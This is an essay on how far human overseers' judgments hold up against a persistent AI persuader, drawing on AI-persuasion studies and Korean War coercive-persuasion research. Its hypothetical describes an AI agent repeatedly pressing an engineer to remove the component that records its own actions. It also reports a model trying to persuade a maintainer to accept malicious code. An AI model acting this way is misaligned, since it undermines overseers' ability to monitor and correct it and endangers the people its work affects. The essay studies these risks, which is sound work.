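# Which Human Judgments Hold Up Against a Persistent and Capable Persuader

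## The question, and what it means for a judgment to hold

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person checks, approves or stops what an AI system does. This overseer often learns about the system's work from the system itself, which can explain and defend its proposals in conversation. An AI system can therefore act as a persuader, meaning a person, group or machine that tries to move someone's judgment towards a chosen answer. Psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied persuasion under pressure in settings from prison camps to online experiments. Their evidence bears on which of an overseer's judgments would hold up against a persuader that argues well and does not stop.

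In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a company that makes software for hospitals. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, writes most of the code, and nothing reaches the hospitals until she approves it. On Monday, the agent proposes removing a component that records the agent's own actions. The agent says the component slows the software by a third and duplicates another monitor. She refuses. The agent returns on Tuesday with new measurements, on Wednesday with a redesign that meets her main objection, and on Thursday with a hospital's complaint about slow screens. The agent is polite in every message, and most of its claims are true.

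The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cybersecurity test, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) reports that the attempt failed because a human reviewer caught it.

Persistence matters partly because the agent can try again after each refusal, while a single approval may be hard to undo. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because the engineer may grow suspicious or tired and the agent can drop arguments that failed. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) attribute the new risks of persuasion by generative AI to this kind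 of reciprocal, prolonged exchange. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems also degrades the capacities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on automation research and does not itself measure overseers.

For the engineer, a capable persuader is one that produces more relevant argument than she can answer in the time she has. Volume alone helps a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and began almost at once. But people can still resist a capable persuader. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts current systems somewhere between the median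 person and the median professional once persuasion includes everything people do to influence one another, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the laboratory results have carried over into the wider world.

### Seven judgments inside one decision

The engineer has one button to press, but her decision rests on several judgments, and there is no reason to expect them all to give way together.

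| Judgment | In the engineer's case | What could settle it, apart from the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Does the component slow the software by a third? | Her own timing test |
| Fact she cannot check | Would the other monitor catch every fault that this one catches? | Months of expert work, or a future accident |
| Attitudinal judgment | Is the extra speed worth a thinner record? | No agreed test |
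| Moral limit | Would she ever release patients' data without their consent? | A commitment she made beforehand |
| Trust in the source | How much weight does the agent's report deserve? | The agent's record on claims that she did check |
| Memory of what was agreed | Did she say last month that the component could go after an audit? | A log that the agent cannot edit |
| "I am not being manipulated" | Is she weighing the case or giving way to it? | Comparison with people who heard the opposite case |

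A judgment is checkable if a person can test it against a fact, a calculation or an outcome that the persuader does not control. Whether she can do so depends on her time and tools. A claim that an engineer could check in a week is uncheckable if she must decide by five o'clock. An agent that makes forty claims in an afternoon leaves her too little time to check most of them, even if it never lies.

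The engineer has to take on trust or leave whatever she cannot check. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the system will not be like a salesman, because believing it will usually be in the listener's own interest, so the hard part is noticing the occasion when something is off. The engineer's agent has probably been right hundreds of times, and she loses hours when she doubts it. Trust is also a poor guide to behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a particular piece of advice, and notes that someone may rely on a system without trusting it much.

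An attitudinal judgment concerns what is good, wise, promising or acceptable, where no agreed test exists. People expect to keep these decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that the agent does the coding and calculation while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The trial behind that article gave some reason to doubt this assumption. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option. The analysts chose the favored option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected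 by chance.

Both options were defensible, so no individual analyst made a mistake, and the agent was not hostile. A persuader can settle such questions without intending to mislead. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an earlier forum essay, raised a similar worry that the larger danger may lie in a world where developers have solved alignment in the narrow sense that AI systems do roughly what people intend, but people still lack the philosophical competence to cope with persuasive technology.

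Moral limits are closely related to attitudinal judgments, but a person sets a limit in advance so that a good argument heard later will not be enough to move it. Refusing to listen, which is a defect in someone estimating how fast a program runs, may be exactly what the limit is for. The drawback of refusing is that a limit that was mistaken from the start will stay mistaken.

The last two rows of the table concern the overseer's knowledge of her own past and her own mind. In the same trial, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations of those decisions were less reliable. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

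Experience may not help with this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The professionals averaged seven to nine years in the trade, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but the professionals largely denied it. "I am not being manipulated" is therefore a judgment that people may be unable to check by introspection. An analyst in the coin-flip trial could not have detected the agent's influence by examining her own reasons, because they were good ones. The influence showed only when the researchers compared her group with people whose agent had argued the other way.

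### Robust is not the same as stubborn

A judgment is robust if it stays about as accurate when a persuader argues for the wrong answer as when no persuader is present. Suppose 100 reviewers look at the same proposal and 80 reach the right answer alone. A persuader then argues for the wrong answer and convinces 30 of the 80. Accuracy drops from 80 to 50 percent, so the judgment was not robust.

By the definition, the judgment of 100 reviewers who never listen to anyone is perfectly robust. If 80 are right before the persuader speaks, the same 80 are right afterwards. But the other 20 began wrong and would have stayed wrong even if the AI system had argued for the right answer, so reviewers like these get no benefit from a system that knows more than they do.

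A study therefore needs to measure both harmful change and useful correction. Harmful change is the share of initially correct people who switch to the wrong answer after hearing a case for it, here 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent. Useful correction is the share of initially wrong people who switch to the right answer after hearing a case for it. If 12 of the 20 would switch, useful correction is 60 percent. The reviewers who never listen score zero on both measures because they never change their answers.

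Researchers who study AI advice have an equivalent pair of measures. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance = (cases that begin wrong, receive right advice and end right) ÷ (cases that begin wrong and receive right advice).
- Relative self-reliance = (cases that begin right, receive wrong advice and end right) ÷ (cases that begin right and receive wrong advice).

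Useful correction is the first ratio. Harmful change is one minus the second ratio, or 50 out of 80 (62.5 percent) in the example. Both ratios count only cases in which the person and the advice disagree at the start, so they leave out cases in which a reviewer starts out wrong and the persuader reinforces the error. This is a serious omission when an engineer is already half inclined to approve.

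The two numbers also allow a rough estimate of when listening helps. If nobody who already agrees with the system changes sides, the reviewers who listen get 92 out of 100 right when the system argues for the right answer, and 50 when it argues for the wrong one. If the system is right on a share *p* of proposals, they average 92*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which exceeds the stubborn reviewers' 80 once *p* passes 30/42, or about 71 percent. Many AI systems would easily exceed that share on routine work. But the calculation gives every proposal equal weight. A system could be right about hundreds of small changes and wrong about the one that removes its own monitor, and listening would still give the higher average.

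It is much easier to make people more stubborn or more trusting than to make them discerning, so an overseer who rejects advice more often has not necessarily become better at judging when to reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, with correct advice overridden in 20.8 percent of all trials and incorrect advice in only 9.7 percent. That split depends partly on how often the advice was correct, so the comparison between interfaces is more informative. The interface changed how often people followed the advice but had no detectable effect on how often they caught its errors.

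It is uncertain how far such results apply to a professional overseer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and most scored each piece of advice separately, with little attention to how reliance develops over time.

Neither ratio can be calculated for attitudinal judgments, because there is no answer key. Researchers have used three substitutes. The first is the percentage-point shift, which is the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with people who had a neutral conversation. The second is the coin flip in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, since a judgment that follows a coin is not following the evidence alone. The third is the person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, researchers drew up a value profile for each participant and built AI advisors that matched the decision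 those values favored, the reasons behind it, or both. The first two methods detect a change in judgment but not whether it was an improvement. Researchers can use the third to assess improvement, but only by assuming that the values people reported at the outset are the right standard.

### Saying yes and believing it

If the engineer approves the change on the ninth day, she may have come to believe that the component is redundant, or she may just want the messages to stop. The first would be conversion, which means coming to believe what the persuader wants and still believing it once the pressure is gone. The second is compliance, which means saying or doing what the persuader wants, whether or not one believes it.

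The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began to separate expressing agreement from changing one's mind in the 1950s. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an early experiment in which seventh-grade students heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their views and then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to agree with the speaker and assured of a reward for doing so, while others had more freedom. The students under pressure agreed more with the speaker in their essays, but a separate questionnaire showed that the freer students had changed their minds more.

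Kelman concluded that two categories were too few, because some people really do change their beliefs but keep the new ones only while something outside supports them. He called this middle process identification, because the belief depends on a relationship with the source. He based this category on accounts of religious conversion and of "brainwashing", the disputed claim that psychological techniques can override a person's will and replace their beliefs. He used the term internalization for change that a person has fitted into their own values and that no longer needs the source. Internalization corresponds to conversion as defined above.

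A second experiment tested the scheme. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control resources that the students needed, one was attractive to them, one was credible, and the fourth had none of these advantages. The students then filled in three questionnaires, each under conditions that made the speaker more remote. They agreed with the powerful speaker only when they thought that speaker would see their answers. Their agreement with the attractive speaker lasted as long as they had the speaker in mind. Their agreement with the credible speaker did not depend on whether the speaker would see their answers or on whether they had the speaker in mind.

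The distinction affects which safeguards could help the engineer. If she merely complied, a colleague who asked for her private opinion would learn what she really thought, although the change might already be running in the hospitals. If her belief depends on daily contact with the agent, a week away before the final decision might restore her earlier view. Neither safeguard would help after a conversion, because she would give the same answer in private and after a week away, and she would argue for it to her colleagues.

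### Why study captives and cults

Short experiments provide little evidence about durable change. The median conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes, and Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, notes that laboratory results mostly measure attitudes within a single text conversation. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign people to a year of pressure. The best-documented cases of persuasion over months or years come from captivity, including that of Korean War prisoners, and from high-control groups, often called cults, which regulate much of their members' time, contacts and information. These cases show what happens to beliefs after the first fortnight and after the person gets out.

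Unlike a captor, the engineer's agent cannot starve, isolate or threaten people. She can also resign or ask her employer to switch the agent off, though both options have drawbacks because the agent does useful work. In these respects her position is far easier than a prisoner's. In Kelman's scheme, however, control over resources produced agreement that vanished when nobody was watching, while credibility produced agreement that lasted. An AI system's influence rests mostly on credibility, so it may influence fewer people than a prison camp could but convince them more thoroughly. Recorded interviews with students are weak evidence, though, for a prediction about months of conversation.

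Prisoners also knew that their captors were the enemy, whereas the engineer reasonably assumes that her agent is on her side. The agent has far more information than any interrogator had, it does not lose its temper or need sleep, and copies of it can try to persuade every other reviewer in the company at the same time.

Finally, a captor can control nearly everyone a prisoner meets and nearly everything the prisoner reads, which an AI system usually cannot do. The engineer can talk to friends after work and ask a colleague for a second opinion. But the colleague may know about the component only from the agent's summary. Neely recommends that people who approve an AI agent's actions get their context from a source other than the agent's own account. Otherwise, an agent that can't control whom the engineer talks to could still control most of what she and her colleagues know about the decision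 she has to make.

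## What indoctrination did to prisoners in Korea and China

*Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a history of the idea in film and science, recounts that the American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950. He gave it as a translation of *hsi nao*, "wash brain", a phrase Chinese informants used for the Communist program of political re-education. Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists had combined Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes with modern technology to manipulate minds. The Korean War made this seem plausible. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, describes the best-known scandals. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable of the Marine Corps and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare. After the armistice of 1953, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go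 home and moved to China.

People soon applied the word "brainwashing" to almost anything Communists did. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton mentions an American visitor to Moscow who said the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth. Lifton thought the Chinese program behind the word, which he called thought reform, was real and unusually powerful, but he rejected the popular image of an irresistible method of mind control.

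Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, examined recently released prisoners and consulted experts on Communist police systems. They concluded that the interrogation methods were refinements of police practices, many of them older than the Russian Revolution. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, in *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), found that the captors in Korea had not drugged their prisoners, since withholding food or sleep worked as well and was more practical. Hinkle and Wolff did not name their experts, and they used material assembled for the committee, so the two inquiries were not fully independent.

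In its alarm, the public also confused two groups of prisoners. North Korean and Chinese forces captured 7,190 American servicemen and held them in camps. The captors mainly wanted propaganda from them. In mainland China, the authorities arrested several hundred Western civilians, including missionaries, doctors and businessmen, and put some of them through a much more intensive program meant to change their beliefs. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning soldiers for the US Army and later studied the civilians, preferred the term "coercive persuasion", meaning persuasion of people who cannot leave.

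### Civilians in Chinese prisons

The police usually did not tell a prisoner the charges against him. They told him his crime was obvious to everyone else and his first task was to understand it. Any act that might ultimately have harmed the Chinese people counted as a crime, even if he had meant no harm. In *Brainwashing*, Schein (1960) divided what followed into two phases.

He called the first phase "unfreezing". Interrogators deprived the prisoner of sleep, made him stand or squat for long periods, and chained his hands behind his back if they thought he was not trying to reform. He could not send or receive mail. Most prisoners shared a cell with several Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and believed that the whole cell could advance only if the newcomer did. A manacled prisoner needed these cellmates to feed him. They reviled him around the clock for weeks or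 months, and refused to accept that he was a doctor or a missionary rather than just a criminal.

Some of their accusations had some truth to them. They pointed out that most missions employed Chinese people as cooks and houseboys. They told a prisoner who took up too much room while sleeping that he was selfish. They appealed to values that prisoners already held, such as unselfishness and peace, and that prisoners could not honestly claim to have lived up to.

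The second phase, "changing", began when the prisoner, who had regarded his cellmates as agents of the prison, realized that some of them meant what they said and were trying to reform themselves. He felt guilty about his hostility and tried to understand their point of view. He came to identify with one or more of them and began to judge his own past by their standard. They responded with help and friendship, which ended his terrible isolation. They also coached him and told him quickly whether he was on the right track, but this feedback could only teach him which answers they would accept. It was not ground-truth feedback, in which a source other than the persuader tells a person soon after a decision whether it was right.

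The confessions this process produced were often accurate about events. Schein describes how a prisoner could come to see that innocent letters about a trip through a farming area might have given economic information to the American enemy. The authorities wanted him to see that something he had really done was criminal from the Communist point of view, not to invent a crime. He could accept this without changing his beliefs about what the letters said or why he wrote them, and no test could have shown him that the new standard was wrong.

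Schein thought that whether the change lasted depended on how far the prisoner fitted the new attitudes into his other values and whether people at home supported those attitudes. He limited his account to perhaps no more than 50 Westerners. Many of the others held study sessions as a daily ritual, sat in solitary confinement, or shared cells with fellow "reactionaries". He thought real conversion required both a predisposition in the prisoner and a highly effective prison built around the group cell. These limits mattered later, when litigants in disputes over high-control groups used Schein's and Lifton's work in court.

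*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) gives the fuller version of this account, based partly on interviews with 15 people three to five years after their imprisonment. The researchers looked for people who had experienced the full force of thought reform and had either been influenced or successfully resisted. They did not try to draw a representative sample, and they asked readers to treat many of their assertions as hypotheses.

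Some of the released prisoners who reached Hong Kong misjudged both what they had done and what had been done to them. One insisted on having been guilty of spying and said of the prison, "We had no pressure put on us." There was no evidence that these people had worked for the US government, and other prisoners' accounts, along with their own later ones, showed that they had been treated brutally. The analysts in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues made a much milder error about what had been done to them when they justified their choices without mentioning the agent that had steered them.

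### Twenty-five confessions and what became of the beliefs

In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, Lifton interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals and 25 Western civilians whom China had expelled. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), an Air Force officer's thesis at the US Naval War College, summarizes the results. The Westerners included 12 Catholic priests, a Protestant minister, four businessmen, two journalists and two physicians. All 25 had confessed to something, after anywhere from two days to several weeks.

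A French doctor whom Lifton called Charles Vincent made a "wild confession" to nonexistent espionage two days after his arrest. Father Francis Luca, an Italian priest, had expected to be arrested and had promised himself he would say nothing false. He held out for about two weeks. He told Lifton that when he was confused and could no longer endure it, he wondered why the interrogators did not just tell him what they wanted him to say. By then he was complying, but he could not find the answer that would stop the pressure because the interrogators also demanded sincerity.

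Lifton's 100 percent confession rate does not apply to Western prisoners in general, because he chose people who had been through the program. Schein reports that China released many prisoners who apparently never made a damaging confession. Others confessed but repudiated their confessions as soon as they were free.

The Chinese intellectuals went through reform in universities or special "revolutionary universities". Their final confessions required them to denounce their fathers, in a culture where a son showed disrespect merely by speaking or writing his father's name. Wolters treats this as evidence that the pressure could overcome the deepest commitments. But he also notes that all 15 came from a rebellious generation and that many were already breaking with tradition, so the program may have pushed some of them in a direction they were already going. Lifton (1968) later recalled that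 his Chinese subjects had passed through a series of beliefs and emotional involvements and could readily give up each one for another.

Lasting conversion was rare among the Westerners. Schein described what happened to the Americans who showed Communist influence on release, but he didn't say how many had each outcome. Some reconsidered after returning home and wondered how they could have believed what they had professed. Others went back and forth between the Communist and Western positions. Others kept their new beliefs, still thought themselves guilty, and tried to live by the ethical principles they had learned in prison, even where this made them unpopular. Only this last group clearly meets the definition of conversion, because their beliefs lasted after the pressure ended and despite their unpopularity. The first group had held their beliefs while they were among people who shared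 them, which is closer to what Kelman called identification.

Conversion is also too narrow a measure of harm. *Mao's Cure for Thought*, a review of Lifton's book, reports that all of his subjects were psychologically affected and that his follow-up interviews confirmed this.

### Soldiers in Korean camps

Of the 7,190 soldiers captured, 2,730 (38 percent) died. Schein places most of the deaths in the first six months of captivity. Many of the men captured by the Chinese had expected torture, but some were greeted with an outstretched hand and the words "Congratulations, you have been liberated." Their captors told the prisoners that they were misguided people, not enemies, and that anyone willing to learn would be treated leniently. The Chinese expressed concern about the lack of food and medicine and blamed it on American bombing. Schein thought this sympathy made it harder for the prisoners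 to unite around hatred of the enemy.

In the permanent camps, the Chinese broke up the prisoners' organization. They separated the officers, and later the sergeants and corporals, from the other men. They appointed low-ranking or cooperative prisoners to lead the squads and removed any natural leader who emerged. They banned any activity they had not sponsored, including religious services. They also recruited informers and let the prisoners know that even private conversations reached the authorities, so that no prisoner could be sure he could trust even his best friend.

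Interrogators would show a prisoner military information in a comrade's handwriting. The comrade might only have agreed to copy it from a manual the Chinese already had, but the prisoner did not know this and concluded that others were talking. Camp newspapers published similar material, which made collaboration look normal.

The Chinese delivered mail only if it was innocuous or contained bad news. When a prisoner asked why he had no letters, they usually told him that none had come, so his family must have abandoned him. His own letters went out only if he included propaganda about peace. The camp libraries held only pro-Communist literature.

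The rewards were small by ordinary standards: fresh fruit, cigarettes, extra food, or a prize for an essay in the camp newspaper. A cooperative prisoner could also become a "progressive" and wear a peace dove on his lapel. Schein thought this status was perhaps the most important reward, because it let the man have meaningful relationships again after the captors had deprived him of company.

The Chinese also began with very small demands. Most prisoners had to sign a long list of camp rules soon after arrival. Months later, the commandant might accuse a man of a serious crime for something as minor as spitting in a forbidden place, then offer to spare him if he criticized himself in front of his company. Many prisoners turned the ceremony into a joke. TIME's review of sociologist Albert Biderman's *March to Calumny* quotes a soldier who solemnly promised never again to call a particular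 guard a dirty son of a bitch. Schein reports that watching a comrade humiliate himself still affected the others. He observed that the Chinese always required some participation, however trivial, and repeated their demands endlessly.

A first concession could then become a reason for the next one. Schein (1963), in *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*, explains that the captors would tell a man who had broken his own army's rules that he would be punished at home, so he might as well go further. He suggests that some of the dramatic defections may have grown out of guilt over a series of cooperative acts. A man could go this far without being persuaded that Communism was true if he believed it was too late to turn back.

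Attempts to persuade the men about politics mostly failed. The prisoners had to attend daily lectures and discussions, but the lectures were crude. One speaker told them that very few Americans owned cars, which they knew from experience was false. Former factory workers told the committee that they had heard the arguments before at home. Themes such as the plea for peace had more appeal, and many prisoners signed petitions that they might have refused to sign if the text had praised Communism. The committee found that the instructors often knew more about American politics and history than the prisoners did, and poorly informed men could not answer them. Knowing a subject helped protect the prisoners from persuasion, but the lecturers' obvious mistakes make the prisoners look harder to persuade than they were.

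### Who collaborated, and how many

The largest study of the soldiers, which Wolters reports in detail, came from a team under the psychologist Julius Segal that examined the histories and camp conduct of 3,323 returned Army prisoners. The team classed 15 percent as participators, men recommended for court-martial or dishonorable discharge. Another 5 percent were resisters, men who had been recommended for decorations or had committed at least two distinct acts of resistance. The remaining 80 percent fell in between. The researchers then compared 238 participators, 138 resisters and 203 men from the middle group. These samples covered roughly half of the participators and most of the resisters, but fewer than one in twelve of the middle group.

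Participators and resisters did not differ significantly in age, education, civilian occupation, marital status, religious preference, geographic origin, rank, or length of military experience. The middle men, by contrast, were less educated, less experienced as soldiers, and more withdrawn, and they spent more of their captivity alone. They received almost no punishment or favors. Many of them seem to have avoided choosing by giving both sides as little as possible.

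Participators and resisters differed most clearly in their response to promises of reward, which influenced 92 percent of the participators and 10 percent of the resisters. These figures may overstate how well response to rewards predicts participation, because a man who took favors for cooperating was more likely to be recommended for court-martial, which affected how the team grouped him. The participators came home physically healthier than the resisters, but with more neurotic symptoms.

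The resisters also suffered the most abuse. More than three quarters of the participators had experienced little or no threat or physical abuse, and only 3 percent had been severely mistreated. The captors punished men who had already resisted and had no reason to beat those who cooperated, so these figures don't show that abuse strengthens resistance.

According to TIME, Biderman argued that the more serious collaboration often came from the prisoners who had resisted hardest, because they brought more punishment on themselves than they could take. This differs somewhat from Segal's account, perhaps because Segal studied soldiers, while much of Biderman's own research concerned airmen, whom the Chinese pressed hard to confess to germ warfare. Both patterns could have occurred, with some men giving in after little resistance and others only after a long fight.

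Schein also identified types among the prisoners. Those who collaborated included opportunists, frightened men, men who told themselves they were gathering intelligence, and younger men whose low status at home made the message attractive to them. This last type fits poorly with Segal's finding on background. Those who resisted included well-integrated men with secure ties to a group, but also chronic troublemakers who had opposed authority all their lives. The troublemakers would have scored well on any measure of holding out, but they would presumably have been just as hard to persuade if the authority had been right.

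The debate at home centered on the share of prisoners who had collaborated, but estimates of that share depended almost entirely on the criterion for collaboration. Schein reported estimates from 10 to 70 percent and considered them meaningless, because the criterion was ambiguous and the prisoners themselves had found it difficult to judge what collaboration was.

| What people counted | Share of prisoners | Source |
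|---|---|---|
| At least one act of collaboration, on the broadest criterion | 70% | Schein |
| Collaboration, in the figure that military officials gave the press | About 33% | TIME |
| A recommendation for court-martial or dishonorable discharge | 15% | Segal, through Wolters |
| At least one act of collaboration, on the narrowest criterion | 10% | Schein |
| Serious offenses that could lead to charges | 4% | Defense Advisory Committee |
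| Giving in to brainwashing, by Biderman's count | 0.3% | TIME |

Biderman argued that the press figure was a slander on the prisoners. Much of the supposed collaboration involved acts no prisoner could avoid, such as writing home on paper printed with doves of peace. He thought some officials had exaggerated the problem because they wanted more discipline in the Army. By his count, only 12 of about 4,000 prisoners gave in to brainwashing. Schein also found almost no ideological conversion, although the camps produced a great deal of compliance.

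The 21 Americans who refused repatriation do not clearly contradict this, even though they outnumber Biderman's twelve, because refusing to go home does not prove belief. Some of the 21 were accused of informing on other prisoners and had reason to fear what would happen to them at home. The committee judged that few were sincere converts and that opportunism and fear of reprisal had influenced some of them. But it was judging from a distance, because the men had gone to China, and it was defending the reputation of the armed forces. Even if all 21 had been converts, they would have been about half a percent of the prisoners who survived.

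### Where the prisoners' judgment failed

Schein wrote that much of the collaboration was unwitting or showed very poor foresight. Many men did not know how skilled their captors were at propaganda or realize how their own conduct would look at home. The soldier who copied out a manual was right that he gave away no secret, but he did not foresee that an interrogator would use the page to break the next man's trust in him.

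Even senior officers found it hard to decide what counted as collaboration. The Chinese would threaten to punish the whole group severely unless its highest-ranking officer signed a peace petition and ordered his men to sign it. If he sought a compromise to keep his men alive, junior officers might take it for collaboration and stop obeying him. No officer could test whether a threat to shoot one man in ten was a bluff without risking lives. Investigators later found collaboration hard to judge too, even with colleagues, files and enough to eat. They questioned the conduct of 565 returned prisoners, then cleared 373 of them or dropped their cases.

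The civilians misjudged their own guilt, as the letters about farmland show. Soldiers could make a related mistake after giving one forbidden answer, by exaggerating what they had done and concluding that they had nothing left to protect. Their captors encouraged this mistake because it made the next concession easier.

Schein's main explanation was that the prisoners had lost the people they could check their thinking against. He called the opinions, beliefs and knowledge of others a person's most important source of validation. A soldier who suspected everyone of informing could not ask a friend whether signing a petition was harmless. A civilian in a group cell was always surrounded by people who agreed with one another. Schein thought this unanimity was almost impossible to resist psychologically, and he cited Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. Neither the soldier nor the civilian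 could consult anyone who was both trustworthy and independent of the captor.

Several observations fit this explanation. The committee found that soldiers who had served in the same unit for years nursed one another through illness and cooperated little with their captors. In WNYC's recorded *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, Biderman said that compliance and resistance probably depended more on the situation than on moral character, and that nobody had complied or resisted completely. But isolation always came with other hardships. Schein himself wrote that exhaustion and starvation impair judgment, and no study compared equally hungry men with and without friends. The Chinese pressed 78 men to confess to germ warfare, and 38 signed confessions while 40 did not. The committee suggested that pride in one's unit helped explain the difference, but did not show that the 40 came from closer-knit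 units.

### Preparation and the Code of Conduct

Returned prisoners complained most often that nobody had told them what to expect. Biderman's *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity* found that very few had seriously considered that they might be captured, even among those with some training for it. Of the 235 surviving Air Force prisoners, 137 had received special training, but in most cases it covered only escape and resistance to interrogation. In an anonymous questionnaire, more than two thirds said that their treatment had differed markedly from what they had expected, and these men split almost evenly on whether it was better or worse. Biderman attributed some of the surprise to an image of a purely cruel captor, which did not match most survivors' experience and may have left men who had prepared only for torture unsure how to respond to a sympathetic interrogator.

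The Department of Defense responded with rules for prisoners. The committee considered two policies. Under the "Spartan" policy, a prisoner would give only his name, rank, service number and date of birth. The other would let prisoners sign anything and announce that all such statements were worthless. Supporters of the more lenient policy argued that every man has a breaking point and that nearly every prisoner in Korea had told his captors something. The committee feared, among other things, that a signed confession would let the enemy treat a man as a war criminal and deny him the protection of the Geneva Conventions.

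It chose a line of resistance with fallback positions. A prisoner would begin by giving only the four permitted facts. If coercion drove him beyond them, he would resist again at the next point, and he would never disclose vital military information or become disloyal. President Eisenhower issued the resulting Code of Conduct on August 17, 1955, as Executive Order 10631. Its six articles also require prisoners to keep faith with one another and accept no special favors from the enemy. Article V lists the four facts and continues, "I will evade answering further questions to the utmost of my ability." It then forbids any oral or written statement disloyal to the country or harmful to its cause.

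Schein thought that a rule of near-silence would fail because captivity could last for years and a prisoner had to talk about food and work. If a guard asked whether he wanted more bean paste, reciting his service number would not help him much. But if he answered, he broke the rule as he understood it. Since nobody could keep the rule, this might become his first concession, and the captor could then begin to exploit his guilt.

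Schein did not want to rely on the prisoner's judgment in the moment either, since the captor could always wear him down until he judged poorly. He proposed rules that set goals, such as giving away no military information and hurting no fellow prisoner, and let the prisoner choose how to meet them. Some men in Korea had hidden what they knew by refusing to talk, and others by talking endlessly. He wanted soldiers to discuss in advance how they might react if captured, including what they would think of a friend who gave in. He also wanted the government to announce that it expected some coerced confessions and would not regard the men who made them as disloyal. This would have made a confession less useful as propaganda and weakened the captor's hold over the man who had signed it.

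Wolters tested the Code against the cases of nine men captured after it came into force. Lieutenant Robert Frishman, whom the North Vietnamese held from 1967 to 1969, wrote statements for them under torture and later said that Article V had caused guilt. Major James Rowe, whom the Viet Cong held for five years until he escaped, gave more than the four facts but repeated the same lies until his interrogators were unsure what to believe. He signed no confession. He told of a fellow officer who followed Article V exactly, revealed nothing, and was executed.

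Wolters concluded that Article V had never been realistic for prisoners under cruel treatment. Nine cases are too few to establish how well the Code worked, and he had no comparable group without it. But Rowe's account shows that a man could abandon the first line and still hold a later one, as the committee had intended. Similarly, if the hospital engineer regards every small compromise with her agent as a failure, the first may make the next seem less important, so she would do better to decide beforehand which moral limit she must keep even after giving up others.

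### What the prisoners' evidence leaves out

All of these interviews were with people who had come back. The dead may have differed from the survivors, for example by resisting more openly or giving up hope. Biderman called the survivors a very biased sample and estimated that they made up only about half of all prisoners. Lifton's Chinese subjects had left for Hong Kong, so his study could hardly include anyone whom thought reform had made a contented citizen. Schein described superficial compliance in China but thought the message had strongly affected a serious younger generation. He left open whether the program had worked much better on the Chinese population than on foreigners.

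The survivors also had reasons to shape their accounts. The US government paid returned prisoners special compensation for their confinement, but excluded men who had voluntarily aided the enemy. Some returned prisoners also faced prosecution. A man who had briefly believed in Communism therefore had little incentive to say so. Biderman suspected that some respondents emphasized how badly the enemy had treated them to quiet doubts about their own conduct. Later interviews could not establish exactly when a prisoner had changed his mind, or separate what he had believed from what he could later admit.

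The studies also cannot separate the effects of argument from those of hunger, cold, illness and fear of death. If a prisoner signed a petition in exchange for food, we learn little about whether he would have signed it when well fed. The high rates of compliance are therefore a poor guide to the engineer's case.

The soldiers' low conversion rate is no better a guide to the engineer's case, because they had seen comrades die and some of what the lecturers told them was plainly false. The civilians who changed most did so after they came to trust the people in their cell, which is closer to the engineer's situation.

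## Recruitment into high-control groups and the dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s, "brainwashing" became a popular explanation for why young adults in the United States and Western Europe, who were not prisoners, were giving up careers to work full time for new religious groups. The best known was the Unification Church, whose members, popularly called Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. They spent long hours selling flowers on the street and were willing to marry people they had never met. Many came from educated, middle-class families, and their parents could not understand what had happened.

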